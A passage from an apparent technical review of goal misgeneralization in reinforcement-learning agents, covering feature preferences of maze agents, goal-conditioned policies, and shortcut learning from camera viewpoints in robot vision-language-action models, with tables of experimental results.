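The product SSᵀ shows how strongly training on one feature affects each of the others. Its diagonal gives the strength of each feature by itself:

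| Feature used in training | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Three of the four shapes are stronger than any colour, but the diamond is weaker than red and blue. If we ignore the small starting values, these numbers imply that training puts 67 per cent of the goal's value on shape for a red cross, but only 44 per cent for a red diamond. Black is weakest, probably because the walls are also black.

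The off-diagonal entries measure confusion between features. Training on the diamond raises the value of the circle (1.28) but not that of the hollow diamond (0.00). The ring is closer to the hollow diamond (0.73) than to the circle (0.25). The network seems to group these objects by whether they are solid or hollow rather than by outline. An agent trained on diamonds would therefore not go to hollow diamonds, even though a designer might expect it to because both are ordinarily called diamonds.

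### Why shape here and colour before

In the similar test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent usually chose the object with the familiar colour. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | IMPALA, a deeper network | IMPALA | three convolutional layers |
| Input in pixels | 64×64 | 64×64 | 128×128 |
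| Width of a maze square in pixels | 2–3 in the largest mazes | about 13 | 16 |
| Training goals | yellow line | yellow, red or white line | four shapes in red, blue or black |
| Agents per goal | several seeds | 100 or more | one per training sequence |

The goals in the largest of the original mazes were so small that they had hardly any shape to learn, which could explain much of the difference from the first experiment. Image size cannot explain the difference from Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, because the shapes there were clearly visible and almost as large as Brown and Young's.

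The choice of objects may matter more. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the apparent colour preference largely to whether an agent used the red or the green grid of the image to find the yellow line. But the red and blue that Brown and Young used each appear in only one grid. Only about half of the agents trained on a pure red line followed the colour, so the evidence for a general colour preference was already weak.

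The alignment of maze cells with the pixel grid may also have made shapes easier to learn. In Brown and Young's mazes, each cell is 16 pixels wide and the filters in the network's first layer move across the image in steps of 4 pixels, so a cross produces the same pattern of responses in every cell. In the simplified Procgen mazes, each cell is 12.8 pixels wide, so the same object lines up with the pixel grid slightly differently depending on where it is. Nobody has tested whether this affects learning.

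Brown and Young attribute the result to convolutional networks generally preferring shape, but the studies they cite only partly support this. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found a strong shape preference in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, found that the preference depends on the labels. Their untrained convolutional network matched objects by colour in 42 per cent of trials and by shape in 38 per cent. It developed a shape preference when trained to name objects by shape and a colour preference when trained to name them by colour, which took fewer examples.

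When colour and shape predict the label equally well, as in the maze, classifiers tend to favour colour. Scimeca and colleagues found this, as did Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who trained two standard image networks on such data in *What shapes feature representations?* After training, colour was much easier than shape to read off from the networks' internal activity. The preferred feature was the one that had been easier to read off before training. The same measurement on Brown and Young's untrained network would show whether crosses stand out from the start. If they do, their result concerns this network and these low-resolution drawings more than shape in general.

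### Training with distractors

A level is distinguishing if it contains a distractor that shares a feature with the goal, such as a red ring in a maze where only the red cross brings reward.

In the model, training strengthens features of the goal in proportion to the probability that the agent misses the goal, and weakens features of the distractor in proportion to the probability that the agent goes to the distractor. A feature that both objects share, such as red, gets both changes, so training strengthens it only in proportion to the probability that the agent reaches neither object.

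With the identity matrix, a start at zero and the same τ as in the earlier example, the equations can be solved exactly. Cross gains twice as much as red, and ring loses as much as red gains:

| Training on a red cross | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of blue cross | Value of red plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| With a red ring as distractor | 1.6 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

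The agent is indifferent between a blue cross and a red plus without the distractor but prefers the cross with it, although it has never seen either object. The agent is still somewhat drawn to red because going to red things was useful earlier, when it reached neither object in many episodes.

The equations also suggest a way to remove an old goal. Suppose the agent that trained on red crosses now trains on red rings, with a red cross in the maze as the distractor. At first it goes to the cross 87 per cent of the time. The first update raises ring and lowers cross by almost the same amount, and it hardly changes red. Showing the agent its old goal without reward therefore removes that goal, which no amount of training on the new goal alone would do.

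### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes (the first object, the second or neither), which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compare the model with four altered versions. One uses only the last stage, one treats both stages as simultaneous, one leaves out confusion between features, and one leaves out confusion and adds values for combinations of features.

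| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Combinations of features, no confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Remembers only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

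The full model picks the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Also excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers accuracy to 79.0 per cent.

Leaving out the first stage makes predictions clearly worse, which supports the finding that early goals persist. Ignoring the order of the stages hardly affects accuracy on the full data. When 75 per cent of the training sequences are used for fitting and the rest for testing, the two errors are 0.153 and 0.155, a difference smaller than the standard error of either. Knowing which goals an agent trained on is thus much more important for predicting what it will pursue than knowing which came first.

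The overall comparison probably understates the effect of order, because it includes agents with only one stage, for which the two versions make the same predictions, and agents whose goals share no feature, for which order should matter little. The last column, where the team fits only to one-stage agents, is a better test. The full model and the version without order should learn practically the same matrix from those agents, so the difference between 0.185 and 0.202 comes from how they combine the stages. This difference supports the sequential account, but it is much smaller than the loss of accuracy from forgetting the first stage.

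A model fitted only to agents without distractors also predicted the agents with distractors well, with an error of 0.154. This result is good evidence for the model's treatment of the training signal, because the fitting data contained no examples of an agent learning to avoid an object.

Brown and Young fitted separate feature values directly to each agent's choices. The error was 0.125, the lowest any additive model could reach. Fitting a separate value for every object reduced it to 0.092. Some agents must therefore value a particular combination, such as a red cross, more or less than the combined values of its colour and shape.

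### One seed and one algorithm

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. They argue that many agents share each feature, so averaging across those agents partly makes up for the missing repetitions. That argument is reasonable for broad findings such as persistence, but less so for results from individual agents, such as the one trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found opposite preferences among agents that differed only in seed, and *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the strength of the shape preference varied greatly with the initial weights.

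All the agents used PPO, the same network and the same kind of maze, and were trained in at most two stages. Brown and Young suggest trying algorithms that learn action values, such as DQN, and acknowledge that much longer training might weaken the influence of both salient features and earlier goals. The projection formula predicts no such weakening, so longer second stages would test it directly.

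Experiments with language models suggest that whether later training removes an earlier preference depends on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, first trained a model to favour the opinions of one political party and then trained it further on a balanced mixture. Supervised training on example answers removed the preference. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left most of it in place. Undoing an extreme preference with this method required a mixture in which a clear majority of opinions opposed it.

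## Agents that are told their goal, 2025 to 2026

Brown and Young's agents had to infer from reward which object was the goal. A designer could instead tell the agent its goal by adding coordinates, a picture of the desired outcome or a written instruction to the network's input. This can prevent the corner shortcut only if training gives the agent a reason to use the information.

A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), each episode has a goal g drawn from a distribution p_g, and the policy π(a | s, g) gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues) uses separate goal distributions for training and testing, because an agent may later receive goals that were rare or absent in training.

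### When the scene gives the goal away

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98 per cent of episodes, and the mouse receives its coordinates in every episode. As in the earlier calculation, a mouse that ignores the coordinates and runs to the corner loses less than 2 per cent of the reward. If the cheese is always in the corner, the coordinates never change, and the network cannot learn what they mean.

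Even when the goal varies, a policy can learn to ignore the instruction if the scene reveals the goal. For example, a robot might have to fetch either a cup or a spoon, with the camera on the left in every cup episode and on the right in every spoon episode. A policy could then fetch the correct object every time by looking only at the camera angle. Whether this shortcut works depends on the joint distribution of the stated goal and the scene. Wang and colleagues attribute this dependence between goal and scene to hidden factors that influence both. In their example, an object's shape affects both what the robot sees and what its goal looks like.

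Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, express the condition as

I_train(T; Z) > 0,

where T is the task in the instruction, Z is an irrelevant visual cue, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. With two equally common tasks and a cue that always matches the task, I is 1 bit. If 2 per cent of the episodes have the other task's cue, I falls to 0.86 bits, and a policy that follows the cue fails in those episodes. A positive value therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but not that the agent will learn it.

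A crossed episode pairs one task's instruction with the other task's cue. It is a distinguishing level for an agent that receives instructions, because the agent's behavior shows whether it follows the instruction or the cue. If all goals are equally likely in every scene, the agent has to use its goal input to do better than chance.

### Random goals on a small grid

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) trains agents under this last condition. Each agent moves on an open 8×8 grid, and its network receives only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 16 moves. The network estimates how valuable each cell is for the current goal, and the agent moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimate, except when it explores at random.

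Dash compared uniform sampling, in which every cell is equally likely to be the goal, with edge-biased sampling, in which the goal is on the boundary in 70 per cent of episodes. The boundary has 28 of the 64 cells, so under edge-biased sampling each boundary cell is the goal about three times as often as each interior cell.

After training, Dash switched exploration off and tested every start with every goal, 4,032 pairs for each of 20 seeds.

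| | Uniform | 70% boundary goals |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all pairs | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Worst and best seed | 0.26 and 0.67 | 0.15 and 0.70 |
| Success with boundary goals | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Success with interior goals | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The last two rows probably describe the training episodes. Their averages, weighted by how often each kind of goal occurred in training, are 0.36 and 0.35, exactly the training success rates that Dash reports. The rows are also too low to average to the figures in the first row.

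Dash concludes that extra practice with boundary goals shifted the agent's competence towards those goals without improving it overall. A shift in that direction is plausible, but the differences are small. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.13, so the difference between two averages of 20 seeds has a standard error of about 0.04.

Because the trained agent always makes the same move in the same cell, Dash could draw an arrow from each cell to the next and follow the arrows. Some paths reach the goal, while others end in a loop or at a cell where the agent keeps walking into a wall. Dash calls all such endpoints attractors.

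The simplest warning sign is how the agent behaves in the cells next to the goal. If it doesn't step into the goal from any of them, it cannot reach the goal from anywhere. Dash predicted failure whenever the agent stepped into the goal from at most half of the neighbouring cells. Under uniform sampling, about half of the goals failed, meaning that their success rate was below 25 per cent. The rule identified 92.9 per cent of the goals that failed, and 92.1 per cent of the goals it identified did fail.

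Success rates could differ greatly between nearby goals. One agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every cell but usually failed to reach (4, 3), because most of its paths ended in a loop in the upper part of the grid. It never reached (7, 3). Even when an agent enters a goal from all four sides, it can fail to reach that goal from farther away if paths from the more distant cells lead to another attractor.

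These failures look more like incompetence than like the corner shortcut. The agent's moves change with the stated goal, so it evidently uses that input. It also had very little training. Its 500 episodes could cover at most an eighth of the possible pairs and contained no more than 8,000 moves, whereas the mice in the 2025 mazes had 200 million. Dash's results therefore show that sampling goals uniformly doesn't guarantee that an agent can reach them all, but they aren't evidence that it leads goal-conditioned agents to learn shortcuts.

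### One goal to explore with, many to learn from

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, always told the agent to reach the same difficult goal. In three of their tasks, a simulated robot arm had to move a block between bins, put a lid on a box or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to move through a spiral maze. Random movement never solved any of these tasks in at least 400,000 episodes. For comparison, they trained other agents with goals that people had chosen to range from easy to hard.

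The agents with the single hard goal learned to reach it considerably more often in all four tasks. They first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid and 15,895 with the peg. Before that, they learned to move the hand, push objects and pick them up.

This result is consistent with the experiments with cheese in a fixed corner, because Liu and colleagues fixed only the goal that the agent pursued while collecting data. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, uses no reward. The critic learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states in other episodes. The policy then learns to reach many of the states in the stored episodes, each of which serves as a goal. The network is therefore trained on a wide range of goal inputs, even though the agent always pursues the same goal when collecting data. When Liu and colleagues also restricted the policy's training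 to the hard goal, its performance got worse.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain why the agent explores without a reward. The critic represents each state as a list of numbers, ψ(s). Under an assumption about how well the critic has learned, the policy maximizes the discounted sum

Σ γ^t ψ(s_t) · ψ(g),

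so the agent seeks states whose representations resemble that of the goal. At first nearly all states do. As the agent explores a region without finding the goal, the critic learns to distinguish the states there, and their resemblance to the goal falls. The agent then goes elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the states on the successful path come to resemble the goal more, and the agent follows that path again. A version that stores its representations in a table behaves in the same way, so the effect does not depend on a neural network.

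Liu and colleagues tested these agents on the easier goals from the comparison, and the agents could still reach many of them, especially in the lid and peg tasks. But these goals lie on the way to the hard one, so the test does not show what an agent would do if told to go in a different direction. An experimenter could find out by giving the agent a goal away from its usual path and recording whether it goes to its usual goal instead.

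The advantage of a single goal also depends on the task and the network. With an easy goal in the spiral maze, a single goal and a range of goals worked equally well. With an impossible goal, the agent moved towards it, got stuck and explored little. When Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's two separate representations with one combined network, the single goal did worse than the range of goals. Park and colleagues are unsure whether this kind of exploration is enough for much longer tasks, such as building a tower of eight cubes, and they add intermediate waypoints.

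### Shortcuts from the agent's own behaviour

Liu and colleagues' agents explored less once they could reach their goal, and more of their experience then came from the paths they already preferred. An agent's own behaviour can narrow its training data in this way even when the designer samples starts and goals uniformly.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) observed an early example in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*. They fixed the goal in a G-shaped maze and placed a simple agent at uniformly random starting positions. Some of the resulting policies reached the goal from only one side. They attribute this to early training, when few episodes succeed and the successful ones in a batch may all approach the goal from the same side. The algorithm then makes the agent move in that direction everywhere. Starting positions close to the goal made this less likely, because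 the agent succeeded from more directions early on. Uniformly distributed starts therefore did not produce uniformly distributed successes, and the algorithm learned mainly from the successes.

In the Frozen T-Maze, described earlier, the coloured signal effectively tells the agent its goal. The agent, not the designer, created the correlation between signals and positions in the maze by always taking the same path for the same signal. Its position was then enough to identify the goal.

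Miguel Suau, a co-author of the original work on this problem, examined a possible remedy in *Breaking Habits*. His simplest example is a corridor with positions 0 to 6. The agent starts at position 2 and must fetch a key at the left end, then open a door at the right end. It observes its position and whether it has the key. In training, an agent that behaves well always has the key when it reaches position 6, so it can learn to move right there without checking for the key. If the experimenter starts it at position 6 without the key, the same rule sends it to the door when it should first fetch the key.

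Policy-gradient methods can weight each action by its Q-value or by its advantage. Here the advantage is the Q-value minus V, the average value of the situations that look the same to the agent. For an agent that pays attention only to its position, V averages over situations with and without the key. Suau calculated the weights for moving right at position 6:

| Probability of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key there | Q-value with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
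|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q-values, every successful move to the right gets the full weight of 1, however common it has become, and a failure gets no weight. With advantages, a routine success has almost no effect, while a rare failure strongly discourages moving right without the key. Suau proves the general relation

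A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here Φ(s) is the part of the situation that the agent attends to, P is the probability of this situation and action among all those that look the same, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the others. The more common a combination of situation and action is, the closer the first factor is to zero.

Subtracting V matters because real batches are small, although it does not change the policy gradient averaged over all possible episodes. When the agent chooses the best action nine times out of ten, it lacks the key in fewer than one in a thousand visits to position 6, so most batches contain no such visit. Training on these batches with Q-values keeps strengthening "move right at position 6", which the network may also apply to situations without the key, whereas training with advantages changes almost nothing.

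Suau tested this in the corridor, the Frozen T-Maze and a third small maze, using PPO and REINFORCE with ten seeds each. When Suau forced agents off their usual paths, those trained on Q-values did badly and those trained on advantages did well, with either algorithm. In the T-maze, Suau also reversed the signal in the agent's memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 100,000 steps, the Q-value agent ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, but the advantage agent still used it throughout the maze.

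The Q-value agent had also settled on one path for each signal, while the advantage agent kept using several. The T-maze result therefore has two possible explanations, and both could be true. The advantage may have directly preserved the agent's attention to the signal, or it may have kept the agent's paths varied, so that its position never became a reliable substitute for the signal.

PPO normally uses advantages, yet PPO agents failed in the original experiments on this problem. Suau suspected that the cause was a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small weights of routine successes large again. When he added this step, agents failed the corridor test. Larger batches partly helped the Q-value agents in the corridor and the third maze but had little effect in the T-maze. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments,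 because all three mazes were built to expose the problem, and he does not claim that advantages guarantee a policy based on the true causes of reward.

The remedy also applies only to correlations that the agent creates, because weighting cannot emphasize exceptions that the designer left out of the training levels.

### Robots that follow the camera

Instructions are often correlated with scenes in robot data, because researchers usually record each task in a particular room with a particular camera position. Vision-language-action models start from a network trained on images and text, then learn from such recordings to imitate the movements that match a written instruction.

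Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. They found that the parts overlap very little visually and that each is much less varied than ordinary image collections. The scene can therefore reveal which part an episode comes from, and so the likely task.

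For two equally large parts with no tasks or viewpoints in common, they derive the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint:

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each part. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The viewpoint still identifies the part in the second case, but four tasks remain, and the robot needs the instruction to choose among them.

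Simulated experiments supported this. Xing and colleagues paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then tested the opposite pairings. More variety within each part of the training data and smaller differences between the parts generally reduced reliance on the shortcut. As performance improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they became able to do the right one. One exception, a policy without language input, did not benefit from more object positions.

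More variety can also make the shortcut worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint, the success rate of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero in the opposite pairings.

They then trained π0, a large pretrained model, on a real robot arm with two cameras. One camera recorded only the first of two tasks, and the other only the second. With the cameras swapped between tasks, the robot succeeded 20 per cent of the time and had a shortcut score of 0.6, where 0 means it never followed the viewpoint. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75 per cent and lowered the score to 0. Using artificially generated images from the other camera's viewpoint instead gave 55 per cent success and a score of 0.15.

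The result with the third object is surprising because the new recordings did not show either of the two original tasks from the other task's camera. A policy that followed the camera whenever the instruction did not mention the third object would still have fitted all the data. The robot evidently learned to use the instruction more generally, perhaps because this was simpler than learning an exception. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the exceptions contradicted the shortcut.

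### Crossing tasks with cues

Gerigk and colleagues asked why models trained on the same recordings differ. They used two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and swapped the viewpoints for testing. They counted a trial as following the viewpoint if the robot first closed its gripper nearer to the other task's bowl. Each model had three seeds and 40 trials for each combination of task and viewpoint.

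They also tested a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, an additional classifier tries to identify the task from the image features, while the image-processing part of the model learns to make this difficult. The image becomes a less stable guide to the task, which should make the instruction more useful. The table gives percentages without and with scrubbing:

| Model | Followed the viewpoint when swapped | Succeeded when swapped | Succeeded with the usual viewpoint |
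|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language network | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| SmolVLA without earlier training on robot actions | 17 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 |

SmolVLA is smaller than π0 and π0.5, so size does not protect a model from the shortcut. Its score of 0 should be interpreted carefully because, without scrubbing, it almost never did the viewpoint's task but rarely completed the instructed task either. As in CoinRun, experimenters have to count pursuit of the wrong goal separately from loss of competence.

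The shortcut rate of some models depended on the seed, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points for the last model in the table. With scrubbing, two of the three π0.5 runs no longer used the shortcut, while the third still followed the viewpoint in about 90 per cent of trials. Similarly, the mice learned to follow different colours after identical training.

Gerigk and colleagues blocked information from the image or the instruction at one layer of the network at a time to see how the cue affects the robot's movements. In the early layers, the image moved the model's plan towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut the correction was weak or went the wrong way. After scrubbing, the researchers could still read the task from the image features, so the models still detected the cue. Similarly,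 the maze network of Mini and colleagues detected cheese even in mazes where it went to the corner.

Making a model attend more to its instruction was less effective. A penalty on attention to the image raised the measured influence of language above 90 per cent, but π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68 per cent of the swapped trials.

On a real robot, the team paired a green cup with the right-hand target and a purple cup with the left-hand one. When they swapped the pairs, the SmolVLA variant with the older network followed the colour in 17.5 per cent of trials. When training also paired the purple cup with a blue towel in the background, the variant followed the cues in every swapped trial. With scrubbing, it followed the instruction every time. Each condition had only one trained model, but the effect of the second cue is large. Similarly, in the dish maze, extra copies of the dish in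 the input made the shortcut more likely.

Task scrubbing needs a label for each task and a suitable strength for the classifier's influence. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength using results from the swapped trials, with one seed. They needed that test to tune the method, much as Gupta and colleagues needed a separate test with random goals to see the benefit of active sampling. Someone who does not suspect that the viewpoint is a shortcut would have neither test. All the experiments used only two tasks.

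Instructions make one part of the problem easier because they define the right choice in a crossed test. In the test with the yellow gem and the red line, someone first had to decide which choice was right.

The shares of exceptions found in the mazes do not apply to robots, because most of the mice learned by trial and error, whereas the robots imitated successful recordings. A single crossed episode would therefore show a robot every correct movement. Xing and colleagues varied the range of viewpoints and tasks, and Gerigk and colleagues varied the model and the strength of the cue. Neither experiment measured what share of crossed recordings would be enough, the equivalent of the 2 per cent in CoinRun and the 10 per cent in the corner maze.
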